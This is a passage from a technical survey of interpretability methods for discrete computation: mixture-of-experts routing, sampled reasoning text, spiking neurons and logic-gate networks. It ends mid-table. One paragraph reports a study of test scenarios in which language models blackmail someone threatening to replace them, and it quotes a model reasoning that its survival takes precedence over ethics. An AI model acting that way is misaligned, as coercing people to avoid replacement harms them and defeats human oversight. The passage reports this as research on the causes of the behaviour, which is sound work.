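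They tried to predict these changes with the five-step second-order correction from Zhang and Wang, which adds curvature to the gradient estimate. They also ran the models with all later expert choices frozen, on 24 questions with 32 combinations of two or three replacements per question. The table gives averages in logits.

| | Qwen3.6 | Gemma4 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the true effect, later choices free | 0.108 | 0.401 |
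| Prediction error, later choices free | 0.055 | 0.122 |
| Size of the true effect, later choices frozen | 0.098 | 0.372 |
| Prediction error, later choices frozen | 0.0002 | 0.0014 |

When the expert choices are frozen, the derivative-based prediction is nearly exact, so almost all of its error comes from experts switching. At least one later layer changed its experts in 91.5% of the combinations for Qwen and 83.5% for Gemma. Taking derivatives at twenty steps instead of five barely reduced the error on a subset of eight combinations per question, from 0.05692 to 0.05691 for Qwen and from 0.115 to 0.113 for Gemma.

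Xu and colleagues therefore model the switches directly:

1. From the original run, they record the router scores and the outputs of the candidate experts, including experts that the router rejected.
2. They use derivatives to estimate how the replacement changes the scores at each later router, and apply the model's real selection rule to the new scores.
3. If the selection changes, they add the estimated effect of the new experts to the later router scores and to the final output.
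4. They do this once with later choices free and once with them frozen, and add the difference to a one-step second-order estimate.

This resembles the attention fix in AtP*. The residual stream carries a signal past each router, so the derivatives between routers remain informative and the method can cross several routers in a row. In a network made only of threshold units, those derivatives would not be informative.

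The new predictor found more of the influential combinations than the five-step correction did. For Qwen, its top five out of 32 included 79.2% of the true top five, compared with 63.3% for the correction. For Gemma, the figure rose from 78.3% to 83.3%, but that gain is about the size of its standard error. On the full set of 158 questions, the average error fell by 60% to 63% for Qwen and by 22% to 47% for Gemma, depending on the benchmark. These results come from 32-bit arithmetic. In earlier 16-bit runs on one benchmark, the reductions were only about 6% and 14%.

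Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes more computation than running the interventions. For one question and 32 combinations on Qwen, building and applying the predictor took about 112 seconds and the five-step correction took 220, while running the edited model took 2.3. For now, anyone who can swap the experts and rerun the model gets exact answers about 48 times faster than with the predictor, so the study is more useful as evidence about why gradients fail than as a reason to use the predictor.

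### What frozen routing hides

Freezing the choices preserves the overall scale of the effects, but it can give a substantially wrong answer about what a particular replacement does in the normal model. For Qwen, the average effect with frozen choices was 91% as large as with free choices, but the frozen and free effects for a given combination differed by 0.058 logits on average, more than half the size of a typical effect. For Gemma, the difference was about 31% of a typical effect.

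Researchers who patch the activations of single experts also have to decide whether to freeze the routing. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, added noise to the subject of prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" and then restored parts of the clean run. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring the whole output of the experts in layer 44 raised the correct answer's advantage by 0.90 logits, and restoring the contribution of one frequently chosen expert raised it by 0.46. In Mixtral-8x7B, the most promising single expert did worse than the other active experts, and the effect depended on which pair of experts was chosen.

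To isolate an expert's contribution, Lu and colleagues removed its output. They did not let the router pick a substitute or rescale the other experts' weights. This measures what the expert contributed on that run, but it does not predict the effect of deleting the expert, because the router would then choose another, which might supply the same fact.

Engineers have a similar problem when they train these models by reinforcement learning. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) explains that the software that generates text and the software that computes gradients can choose different experts even with the same weights and input. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) describes one solution, which is to record the experts used during generation and reuse them during training, while recalculating the weight given to each expert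 so that gradients still flow. But *PR2* (2026) warns that replaying old choices may keep gradients from reaching experts that the router would start to use after an update. Interpretability researchers who generate text with one program and analyse it with another may also be studying experts that did not produce the text, unless they save the choices made during generation.

### Why gradients stop at a sampled token

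The second discrete step occurs in all language models that generate text, with or without experts. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one token and adds it to the model's input for the next step. Reasoning models may write hundreds of sentences this way before they answer.

Suppose the next token is "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" otherwise. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "yes" if the number is below 0.6. If it draws 0.55, a slight change in the probability makes no difference, but lowering the probability to 0.54 changes the token to "no", which may change all the later text. Sampling therefore works like a threshold unit with a random threshold, and its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Always picking the most likely token is an argmax, whose derivative is also zero almost everywhere.

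After the model has generated the text, a backward pass can still run from the answer to the vectors of the earlier tokens. *EKLAV* (2026) notes that during training, gradients pass through the processing of fixed reasoning text but not through the sampling that produced it. For example, suppose that in the prompt Anna has 3 apples and buys 4 more, and the model writes "3 + 4 = 7" before answering "7". The model may copy its answer from the written sum, so the answer's gradient with respect to the 4 in the prompt can be close to zero. But if the 4 had been a 5, the model would probably have written a different sum and answer.

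Nguyen found that when integrated gradients scored all earlier tokens, the model's own generated tokens received 29% of the total and the question received 25%. The 25% understates the question's influence on the whole answer, because the question also shaped the generated tokens. Scoring only the prompt, with the generated tokens held fixed, still ignored this indirect influence. It also replaced nearly half of the five highest-scoring prompt tokens.

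One of the two ways to get a gradient across the sampling step uses the probability of a final answer, averaged over all the texts the model might write. This average varies smoothly with the model's internal values, so researchers can estimate its gradient with the same identity that works for random sets of components, using whole texts in place of sets. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this approach for training a model to write hidden thoughts. It requires many sampled texts and a backward pass for each.

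The other way is to feed the model an average of all token vectors, weighted by their probabilities, instead of choosing one token. *Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?* (2026) does this. The whole process then has a derivative, but the model receives blends, such as 60% "yes" and 40% "no", that never occur in normal generation.

### Resampling reasoning steps

Researchers who want to know whether a reasoning step mattered can let the model continue many times from just before the step and many times from just after it. If V is the share of continuations that reach the original answer, then:

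- effect of the step = V(after the step) − V(before the step)

This method only requires a way to make the model continue a partly written text, so it needs neither gradients nor activations. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) used it in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* on three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. Each model wrote ten solutions to each of 180 mathematics problems, and the researchers generated 50 continuations from every step. In one solution, two sentences began with "Alternatively" and raised a possible error. The first had no effect, but the second led the model to a sign error, and the share of continuations that reached the solution's final answer rose from about 52% to 94%.

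With 50 continuations, each share has a standard error of up to 0.07, so the difference between two shares can easily be off by 0.1. To avoid counting noise, Du and colleagues looked for lasting shifts over the whole sequence of steps. They counted a step as consequential only if it changed the share by more than 0.1 with at least 95% probability. About 2% of the steps in the smallest model's solutions met this criterion. Other language models that read the solutions were poor at identifying these steps, especially in correct solutions, so resampling provided information that was hard to get from the text.

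A necessary step can score zero. If the model must work out part of a logical formula and always does so correctly, writing that part down doesn't change the chance of reaching the answer. Du and colleagues accept this because their measure is meant to show where the outcome was still open, not which statements the answer depends on.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) narrowed the comparison to continuations in which the model replaced the sentence with one of a different meaning. They ran 100 continuations per sentence on 20 solutions by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. Sentences that set a plan or reconsidered earlier work had larger effects than calculations. When they instead forced the model to answer immediately after each sentence, calculations seemed most important, because a plan has no visible effect until the model carries it out.

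The method takes a lot of computation. The average solution had 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, so analysing one takes about 30 million tokens if each continuation is as long as the text it replaces. A backward pass through the fixed text would take far less computation, but it would not measure how one sentence changes the next.

Removing a sentence may also fail to remove its content, because the model can restate the idea later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a test scenario in which models blackmail someone who threatens to replace them. When a removed idea reappeared later in the text, they resampled until it no longer did. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after one to four rounds, and removing them barely affected whether the model decided to blackmail. Sentences that formed a plan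 had more influence. Without repeated resampling, all types of sentence had looked about equally important.

### Editing the text and holding it fixed

Rewriting a step by hand takes less compute, but the model's later steps may not follow from the edit. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives the example of changing "5 + 3 = 8" to "5 + 7 = 12" in a solution. The model may continue with 12, correct the 7 to the 3 given in the problem, or continue with 8. Macar and colleagues found that sentences written by hand or copied from elsewhere had little effect on decisions to blackmail. Sentences with similar meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. A weak response to a handwritten edit is therefore poor evidence that a step doesn't matter.

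Researchers can also keep all the later text and block the model's attention to one sentence, as Bogdan and colleagues did to measure how much the predictions for each later sentence changed. This is the equivalent of freezing the experts. It isolates the direct effect of one sentence on another, but the later sentences cannot change in response. The average rank correlation with the resampling results was only 0.20, and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Noise explains some of the disagreement, but the two methods also measure different things. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing a single step while keeping the rest of the text had little effect, because the model could recover the answer from other steps.

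Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared text editing with activation patching. Qwen3-4B followed chains of two to six made-up facts and wrote down each intermediate result. The researchers replaced one result with another whose consequences they knew, either in the text or in the activations of one layer, and then let the model continue. The model gave the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases after text edits and 76.9% after patching, but in only 11.3% after patching at random positions.

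Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the model relies on its written steps. Another explanation is that the patch changed only one layer and left the original word in the text, so the model could still read the old result through other layers. Their upper limit supports this explanation, since patching the underlying fact in the prompt produced the predicted answer only 83% of the time.

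## Spiking networks

A mixture-of-experts model is smooth except where a router changes its choice, whereas every neuron in a spiking network has a threshold. The neuron adds up its input over time and sends out a brief pulse, called a spike, when the total reaches that threshold. Neuroscientists use spiking networks to model the brain, and engineers run them on specialised chips that save energy because most neurons aren't spiking at any moment. The true derivatives through the thresholds are zero almost everywhere, so researchers either replace them with an invented slope or use methods that only read and overwrite the neurons' activity.

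### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

The usual building block is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Terres-Escudero, Del Ser and colleagues (2024), in *Forward-Forward Learning achieves Highly Selective Latent Representations for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use a simple version with two calculations at each time step t:

1. Potential: U(t) = λU(t − 1) + I(t)
2. Spike: if U(t) > θ, the neuron spikes, so S(t) = 1, and its potential returns to 0. Otherwise S(t) = 0.

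I(t) is the weighted sum of the incoming spikes and θ is the threshold. λ is the fraction of the potential that remains after one step, and the rest leaks away. The table follows one neuron with λ = 0.5 and θ = 1. In the first case, every input is 0.6. In the second, the first input is 0.3 and the others are 0.6.

| Time step | Potential, all inputs 0.6 | Potential, first input 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
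| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.05, spike | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 1.09, spike |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 1.05, spike | 0.90 |

The weaker first input delays the first spike by one step and pushes the second beyond the six steps, so the spike count falls from 2 to 1. A smaller reduction of the first input, to 0.5, changes neither spike. The derivative of the spike count with respect to that input is therefore zero, as it would be for any threshold unit. The main difference from an ordinary threshold unit is that the timing of inputs matters. Two inputs of 0.6 in neighbouring steps raise the potential to 0.9, but if they are three steps apart, it reaches only 0.675.

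### Surrogate gradients

Engineers usually train spiking networks with surrogate gradients, for example the slope of a sigmoid with steepness β:

- forward: S = 1 if U > θ, otherwise 0
- backward: slope of S = β × σ(β(U − θ)) × [1 − σ(β(U − θ))]

With β = 10 and θ = 1, a neuron with a potential of 0.9 gets a slope of 1.97, and one with a potential of 0.5 gets 0.07. Training therefore mostly adjusts the weights of neurons close to firing. If training used the true slope, which is zero, no weight that acts through a threshold would change.

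For a single neuron that spikes at random with probability p = σ(β(U − θ)), the surrogate slope is the exact derivative of the neuron's average output, which is p. Gygax and Zenke (2024), in *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks*, note that researchers who work with random binary units call the same technique the straight-through estimator. The forward pass draws a 0 or a 1, and the backward pass treats the result as if it were p.

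With several layers, the exact gradient of the average output depends on every possible pattern of spikes. The surrogate smooths one neuron at a time and treats the previous layer's actual spikes as fixed. Gygax and Zenke showed that this matches an established but biased method for differentiating random programs. But most spiking networks are not noisy, and the matching sigmoid for a noiseless neuron would be infinitely steep. Very steep surrogates make training unstable, so engineers choose a moderate slope that works.

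A surrogate gradient can have the wrong sign. Gygax and Zenke showed this in a small network of sigmoids with steepness 100 by comparing its true gradient with a surrogate gradient that used slopes with steepness 25. One weight affects the output through two hidden units, one raising the output and the other lowering it. Leaving out the positive factors that both paths share, the true slopes give contributions of 0.0035 and −0.0007, so increasing the weight raises the output. The surrogate slopes give 0.0114 and −0.0173, which add up to a negative value and so wrongly predict that increasing the weight lowers the output.

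Surrogate gradients are also, in general, not the gradient of any function. A true gradient integrates to zero around a closed loop, because the function returns to its starting value. Gygax and Zenke moved their network's weights around a circle and found that the surrogate gradients did not integrate to zero, however finely they divided the circle. A surrogate gradient therefore differs from the gradient of a smoothed network, in which the sigmoid replaces the threshold in both the forward and backward passes. For the same reason, the completeness proof for integrated gradients does not cover surrogate gradients.

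### Exact gradients from spike times

Spike times provide a partial exception. In continuous time, a slightly stronger input makes the potential reach the threshold slightly earlier, so the time of a spike varies smoothly even though its presence does not. If V is the potential and a weight w changes by a small amount, the spike time t changes at the rate:

- dt/dw = −(∂V/∂w) / (dV/dt)

For example, if the potential is rising by 0.5 per millisecond when it reaches the threshold, a weight change that adds 0.01 to the potential makes the spike occur 0.02 milliseconds earlier.

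In *Event-Based Backpropagation can compute Exact Gradients for Spiking Neural Networks* (2020), Wunderlich and Pehle used this relationship to build EventProp, a backward pass that sends errors between neurons only at the recorded spike times. In a test with two neurons, its gradients matched finite differences to within one part in ten million. They trained networks with one hidden layer to recognise handwritten digits. *Loss shaping enhances exact gradient learning with Eventprop in spiking neural networks* (2022) extended the method to spoken digits and commands.

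These gradients are exact only while the same spikes occur. If the potential barely reaches the threshold, dV/dt is close to zero, and the derivative of the spike time grows without limit as dV/dt approaches zero. With slightly less input the spike disappears, and the gradient does not include the effect of losing it. A neuron that never fires passes no errors back, like a ReLU with a negative input. For attribution, the same calculation could in principle show the effect of slightly shifting an input spike in time, but researchers would still need to delete the spike and rerun the network to find out whether it mattered.

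### Saliency and integrated gradients with surrogate slopes

*Gradient-based feature-attribution explainability methods for spiking neural networks* (Bitar, Rosales and Paulitsch, 2023) adapts saliency maps and integrated gradients to spiking networks. Both methods explain the number of spikes from the winning output neuron, using surrogate slopes in the backward pass. They give a value for each pixel position at each time step, and summing these values over time gives an ordinary heatmap.

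The path for integrated gradients is harder to construct because a spike is either present or absent and can't be scaled down gradually. For ordinary images, Bitar and colleagues brightened the image gradually from black and converted each version into spikes. For recordings from an event camera, which registers only changes in brightness, they started with an empty recording and gradually added time steps from the original.

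On small greyscale images, a saliency map took 0.026 seconds and integrated gradients took 1.5, compared with 13 for RISE and 50 for LIME. RISE and LIME were good at finding important pixels, and the gradient methods did not outperform them. Integrated gradients did very well on hand gestures filmed with an event camera, where deleting fewer than 5% of the possible spikes, starting with the highest scores, destroyed the network's classification. These tests measure whether the scores are in the right order, but not whether the scores add up to the change in output.

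Attribution scores computed by integrating surrogate slopes along a path probably don't add up to the change in the network's output, especially in deep networks. Suppose x rises from 0.4 to 1.0 and switches on a threshold unit at 0.7. That unit's output h switches on a second unit, which has a threshold of 0.5 and adds 5 to the network's output. With surrogate slopes of steepness 10, integrating the first unit's slope along the path gives 0.905, close to the actual change of 1 in h. But h is always 0 or 1, and at both values the second unit's surrogate slope is only 0.066. The score for x is therefore 5 × 0.905 × 0.066 = 0.30, although the output changed by 5. If the first unit fed the output directly with the same weight of 5, the score would be 4.5.

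In *Softmax-Free Attention in Spiking Transformers as Zero-Temperature Two-Level Systems*, Sotero, Taghipour and Sanchez-Bornot (2026) measured the shortfall in small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The classifiers are transformers with threshold attention, which gives each pair of image patches a weight of 1 if their match score is high enough and 0 otherwise. One version also has spiking neurons, while the other has smooth MLPs, so its only thresholds are in the attention. The spiking version classified 64.4% of test images correctly and the other 60.4%.

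Integrated gradients was run with 64 steps, first on the pixels and then on the attention weights. The table gives the median gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output.

| Path | With spiking neurons | Without spiking neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, starting from black | 24% | 27% |
| Attention weights, starting from a uniform pattern | 6.5% | about 0.01% |

The 27% result shows that threshold attention can produce a large gap without spiking neurons. The path through the attention weights is almost exact without spiking neurons, probably because it sets those weights directly, leaving only smooth operations between them and the output. Adding spiking neurons puts thresholds back between the weights and the output, and the gap returns. Some of the gap on pixels could also come from using too few steps.

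### Heatmaps from spike timing

Kim and Panda (2021), in *Visual explanations from spiking neural networks using inter-spike intervals*, avoided derivatives altogether. They had adapted Grad-CAM to spiking networks with surrogate slopes, but its heatmaps for early layers were blurred, which they attributed to errors that build up as the backward pass goes through many surrogates. Their alternative, the spike activation map, is based on an observation from neuroscience that spikes in quick succession are more likely to make the next neuron fire. It takes three steps:

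1. For each neuron that spikes at time t, give every earlier spike at time t′ a score of exp(−γ(t − t′)), where γ determines how quickly old spikes lose importance.
2. Add up these scores for each neuron. Neurons that are silent at time t get zero.
3. At each image position, add up the results for all the neurons that respond to that position.

With γ = 0.5, a neuron that spiked one and two steps ago scores 0.97, while one that spiked five and eight steps ago scores 0.10. The calculation requires only the recorded spikes, not the weights or the network's output. The heatmaps looked similar to Grad-CAM heatmaps from an ordinary network, but the similarity is weak evidence that they identify what the spiking network relies on.

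Later tests, in which Bitar and colleagues removed the spikes that these maps ranked highest, were less favourable. On encoded photographs, the maps did worse than a random ranking, and reversing the ranking worked better. On event-camera gestures, the original maps worked better than the reversed ones. A neuron that fires often may suppress the predicted class instead of supporting it, and a method that ignores the weights cannot distinguish the two. The maps also took about 8 seconds each, longer than integrated gradients, so avoiding a backward pass did not save time.

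Temporal spike attribution adds the missing weights. Nguyen, Nauta and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Attribution Explanations for Spiking Neural Networks*, start from Kim and Panda's scores for individual neurons and combine them in a forward pass:

1. Score each neuron by its recent spikes. In one version, every silent time step also subtracts a small amount, equal to what a spike would have added divided by the number of neurons in the layer.
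2. Multiply each neuron's score by its outgoing weights.
3. Multiply the results layer by layer and add them up over all paths from an input to an output.
4. Multiply by the probability of each class, calculated from the potentials of the output neurons.

Suppose an input neuron with a score of 0.97 connects to a hidden neuron with a score of 0.6 through a weight of 0.5, and the hidden neuron connects to a class with a probability of 0.8 through a weight of −2. This path contributes 0.97 × 0.5 × 0.6 × (−2) × 0.8 ≈ −0.47, so the negative weight now counts against the class. Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on fully connected networks that classified time series, including recordings from motion and contact sensors in homes. The method identified small sets of relevant inputs, and including silent steps improved the explanations.

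The method treats the network as if signals passed through it in proportion to the scores, and does not test whether a hidden neuron would have fired without a particular input. If two inputs are each strong enough to trigger a neuron alone, both get credit, although the neuron would still fire if either one were removed.

### Thermal integration

Sotero and colleagues developed a method that runs the network with altered thresholds and gives scores that always add up. They add random noise to the threshold of each binary unit, and call the size of the noise its temperature. At temperature zero the unit behaves normally. At infinite temperature it switches on at random, about as often as it normally does for that image, so it carries no further information about the input. Thermal integration starts with every unit at infinite temperature and gradually cools the network:

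1. Divide the image into 64 patches. The units of a patch are the neurons that process it and the attention weights that other patches, or the patch itself, give to it.
2. Heat the units of all the patches and run the network.
3. Choose a patch at random, cool its units to the next of 13 temperature levels, and run the network again. Credit the change in output to that patch. Do the same for the other patches.
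4. Move on to the next level and continue until every unit is at temperature zero.
5. Repeat the process 16 times and average the credits.

Each repetition uses one set of random numbers throughout, so the output changes only because of the cooling. The credits add up exactly to the difference between the normal output and the fully heated one. The method takes 16 × (1 + 13 × 64) = 13,328 forward passes per image. With a single level, it becomes Shapley sampling that heats patches instead of removing them, and needs 1,040 passes.

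The advantage over ordinary Shapley sampling is not having to choose a replacement for removed patches. Shapley scores from black patches and from blurred patches had an average rank correlation of only 0.31. Sotero and colleagues compared ten methods by deleting or inserting patches in order of their scores and measuring the probability of the predicted class. They used black, blurred and grey replacements. The table ranks six of the methods in the spiking classifier, where 1 is best.

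| Method | Passes per image | Average rank | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley sampling, blurred patches | 1,040 | 3.28 | 6.7 |
| Thermal integration | 13,328 | 3.33 | 4.0 |
| Shapley sampling, grey patches | 1,040 | 3.39 | 6.7 |
| Shapley sampling, black patches | 1,040 | 4.39 | 7.0 |
| Integrated gradients, pixels | 64 forward and backward | 6.61 | 8.0 |
| Integrated gradients, attention weights | 64 forward and backward | 8.61 | 10.0 |

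Shapley sampling ranked first on every test that removed patches the same way it does, but fell to the middle or lower ranks on some of the others. Thermal integration never ranked first, but it always came second or fourth. Its advantage is therefore consistency, though it needs 13 times as much computation as Shapley sampling. The single-level version needs the same amount of computation as Shapley sampling and did almost as well on most tests, though it fell to sixth on one.

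The scores are still noisy, and averages from two halves of the 16 repetitions had a correlation of only 0.63. The method also depends on binary units carrying most of the information. In the classifier without spiking neurons, patches can influence the output through smooth MLPs that heating does not affect, and thermal integration came eighth out of ten. Sotero and colleagues have not yet tested it on large networks or on event-camera data.

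### Groups of neurons that fire together

Recordings can also show how neurons in one layer respond to activity in the layer before. *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) examined a spiking version of ResNet-18, an image network with 11.2 million weights that correctly classified 72% of test images among 100 categories. Each neuron could spike at most four times per image, and the average was 0.07. The researchers recorded the responses to 10,000 images, which gave 40,000 time steps per neuron.

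For each neuron, researchers looked for neurons in the previous layer that fired at the same time more often than chance would predict. To estimate chance, they shifted the spike trains relative to one another, which keeps each neuron's firing rate but destroys the coincidences. Between 7% and 14% of the pairs they examined passed a strict test, even though most of the correlations were weak. They then counted how many members of a neuron's group fired together at each step and compared this number with the probability that the neuron fired.

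The relationship resembled a ReLU. The probability stayed close to zero until about 16% of the group fired together, then rose steeply. The group reached this threshold in only about 8% of time steps. In the last layers, a neuron's response reliably indicated the image's category only during these events. Averaging activity over all images, as a difference of means does, could therefore dilute the most informative moments. Knowing which members of the group fired added little to knowing how many did.

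Part of this result follows from how the groups are selected. They consist of neurons whose firing correlates with the target neuron's, so the target is bound to fire more often when many of them are active. A control experiment provides better evidence that the pattern depends on what the network has learned. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer, the ReLU-like responses disappeared and the deeper layers no longer formed coherent groups. However, many group members have no direct connection to the target, and the researchers have not yet tested whether activating or silencing a group changes the target's response.

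### Activating and silencing neurons in a model fly brain

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, did run such experiments, on a much larger network. They simulated the brain of a fruit fly with 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The connections came from a map of a real brain, and the only number they had to choose freely was the strength of a single synapse. Nobody trained the model, and they studied it without gradients:

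1. They activated the neurons that detect sugar and recorded which others fired. At the highest activation rate, 455 did.
2. They activated each of the 200 most responsive neurons separately and checked whether MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthparts, fired.
3. They activated the sugar neurons again while silencing each of the 200 in turn, and measured how much MN9's firing fell.

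Forty-seven neurons responded to sugar and could activate MN9 on their own. Only 14 of these had a substantial effect when silenced. Silencing generally mattered most when the sugar signal was weak, which suggests that a strong signal reaches MN9 by several routes.

Shiu and colleagues then tested the model against real flies. They used light to activate 106 types of neuron and watched whether the mouthparts moved. The model predicted movement for 11 types, and 10 of them produced it. Of the 95 types it predicted would have no effect, 4 produced movement. The predictions also depended on the detailed wiring. Sugar neurons activated MN9 in every simulation with the real connection strengths, but in only 1 of 100 with shuffled strengths.

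One of the failures involved a type of neuron called Phantom, which triggers feeding in real flies, probably by inhibiting a second neuron that would otherwise hold back the feeding circuit. Neurons in the model are silent unless something activates them, so inhibiting the second neuron had no effect. An overwriting experiment on any network can miss an inhibitory pathway if the pathway's targets are already silent. Other failures may come from biology that the model leaves out, such as signalling molecules.

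### Turning spikes into vectors

Probes and sparse autoencoders take a vector of numbers for each input, but a spiking layer produces a sequence of 0s and 1s for every neuron. The simplest conversion is to count each neuron's spikes over the whole run. Counting in shorter windows keeps some of the timing.

| Spike train | Total count | Counts in two windows of four steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 2 | 2, 0 |
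| 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 2 | 2, 0 |
| 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 | 2 | 1, 1 |

These trains all have the same total spike count, and the counts in the two windows distinguish only the third from the others. But the timing may affect the next neuron, which is more likely to fire after two spikes close together than after two far apart.

In some networks, spike timing carries all the information. Bitar and colleagues encoded each pixel as a single spike, whose position among 256 time steps gave the pixel's brightness. Each input neuron therefore spikes exactly once per image, so a probe trained on these neurons' spike counts could learn nothing. Keeping all 256 time steps preserves all the information but makes the vector 256 times as long, so the probe needs far more examples. For neurons that spike at most once, recording only the spike time is more compact, though researchers need a special value for neurons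 that stay silent.

Researchers can instead record the potentials, which vary continuously and show how close a silent neuron is to firing. But a potential mostly reflects recent input. With λ = 0.5, an input from ten steps ago contributes about a thousandth of its original strength, and a spike erases the effect of all earlier input. Potentials can also make a probe look more successful than it should. A probe can distinguish two silent neurons with potentials of 0.6 and 0.9, but neither neuron sends anything to later neurons at that moment.

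Classifiers can extract information from spike trains. *Neurons throughout the brain embed robust signatures of their anatomical location* describes models that predicted a neuron's location in a mouse's brain from its spikes alone, and the results held for other animals and laboratories.

There is very little work on sparse autoencoders for spikes, and no published one appears to have been trained on the internal activity of an artificial spiking network. The closest studies use brain recordings, and several of them do not use spikes directly. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the continuous activations of POYO+, a transformer that decodes calcium imaging from mice. Calcium imaging measures a fluorescent signal that follows neural activity more slowly than spikes do. *Sparse autoencoders for mechanistic insights on neural computation in naturalistic experiments*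 (Costa, Matias and colleagues, 2025) analysed light signals from the fibres of dopamine neurons.

*NLDisco* is a more general tool that applies sparse autoencoders to recordings of many neurons and matches the resulting features to an animal's behaviour or surroundings. *A pipeline for interpretable neural latent discovery* reports that the tool recovered the known features of an artificial dataset. Nobody knows the correct features of real recordings, and the Kempner Institute's *Mechanistic Interpretability* questions whether the features such methods find are the real ones.

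An artificial spiking network would make this easier to test, because researchers could change a feature and rerun the network. Before rerunning it, they would have to turn the altered vector back into spikes. If the vector contains spike counts, many different spike trains match the same counts, and the network may respond differently to each.

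## Binary and logic networks

Like spiking neurons, the units of a binary network send all-or-nothing signals. Their weights take only two or three values, such as −1, 0 and +1. Logic gate networks replace each unit with a gate such as AND or OR. Engineers use both kinds because they run quickly on small, low-power chips. The thresholds and gates make derivatives zero or unreliable, but they let researchers write the network as a logical formula and prove statements about it.

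### Gradients during training and afterwards

Engineers usually train a binary network with a full-precision copy of its weights. The forward pass uses the rounded weights, and the backward pass uses straight-through estimates to adjust the full-precision ones. Engineers discard the full-precision copy after training, which leaves a network of threshold units with the usual zero derivatives.

Logic gate networks are smooth during training and discrete afterwards. Each unit receives two values, a and b, from the previous layer, and 16 different gates are possible for two inputs. Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, give the standard training formula, which blends all 16:

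- unit's output = Σᵢ pᵢ gᵢ(a, b), summed over the 16 gates

The weights pᵢ come from a softmax over trainable numbers. Each gate gᵢ has a smooth formula that matches the gate's output when the inputs are 0 or 1, such as ab for AND and a + b − ab for OR. After training, engineers keep only the gate with the largest weight at each unit. In a classifier, each class has its own group of gates in the last layer, and the network predicts the class with the most gates switched on.

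A backward pass works normally in the smooth network. Fixing the gates can change what the network does, and Yousefi and colleagues report that it can lower accuracy by about 3%. They removed 98% of this gap by adding random noise to the gate weights during training. Each forward pass then used only the gate with the highest resulting weight, while the backward pass still used the blend of gates. *LILogic Net* (2025) reports a final gap below 0.1 percentage points, because the weights concentrate on single gates during training.

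### Does an explanation of the smooth network carry over?

An explanation of the smooth network can be wrong about the discrete one even for a single gate. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) gives the example of a unit with weights of 0.4 on "copy a", 0.3 on "copy b" and 0.3 on "a OR b". For the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the weighted blend outputs 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1, which is closest to OR. But the finished gate keeps only the operation with the largest weight, "copy a", so its output doesn't depend on b. Integrated gradients from (0, 0) to (1, 1) would give a score of 0.55 to a and 0.45 to b in the smooth version, although a should get the whole score in the finished network.

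The small weights that discretization drops can also add up across many units. Suppose 1,000 units each have a weight of 0.99 on a gate that always outputs 0, and 0.01 on a gate that always outputs 1. If the next step adds up their outputs, the smooth total is 10 and the discrete total is 0. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Gerlach, 2026) uses a similar construction to prove that the discrete network can be far from the best one even if the smooth network is optimal and every unit has almost all its weight on one gate. Similar accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the two versions compute their answers the same way. A better check is to run both on the same input and compare their activations gate by gate, which takes only two forward passes.

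Gerlach also tested how well gradients predict the effect of fixing one gate while the rest of the network stays smooth. For the gate with the largest weight, the rank correlation between the predicted and measured change in loss ranged from 0.58 to 0.99 across layers and networks. Fixing this gate usually changed the unit's output very little. When Gerlach chose the gate with the best predicted effect, the output typically changed much more and the correlation fell to between −0.63 and 0.45. Adding curvature reduced the typical error, but large changes remained hard to predict, much as they are in attribution patching.

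Researchers can also differentiate the finished network if they keep the smooth formula of each chosen gate. For AND, the derivative of ab with respect to a is b. This is exactly the effect of switching a from 0 to 1, because the formula is linear in each input separately. The derivative stays exact through many layers if a value reaches the output by only one path, but it can be wrong if there are two. For example, the circuit "a AND NOT a" always outputs 0, so switching a has no effect, but its smooth formula, a(1 − a), has a slope of 1 at a = 0. Gates in real networks often feed several later gates, so researchers would need overwriting experiments to confirm the derivatives.

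### Language models with rounded weights

Engineers often quantise language models, rounding their weights to fewer bits to save memory. A backward pass remains informative if only the weights are discrete. In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) applied integrated gradients to five models with 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit weights and counted the high-scoring neurons in three layers of each model. Rounding to 4 bits raised the count from 966 to 1,104 in Phi-2 and lowered it from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral-7B. They saw no drastic changes overall, but different neurons could matter at each precision even when the counts are similar.

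In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) ran the same sparse autoencoder on the activations of the original and rounded models for identical text, and counted each feature as surviving if its activations in the two models had a correlation above 0.9.

| Bits per weight | Surviving features, Pythia-70M | Surviving features, Gemma-2-2B | Change in Gemma's perplexity |
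|---|---|---|---|
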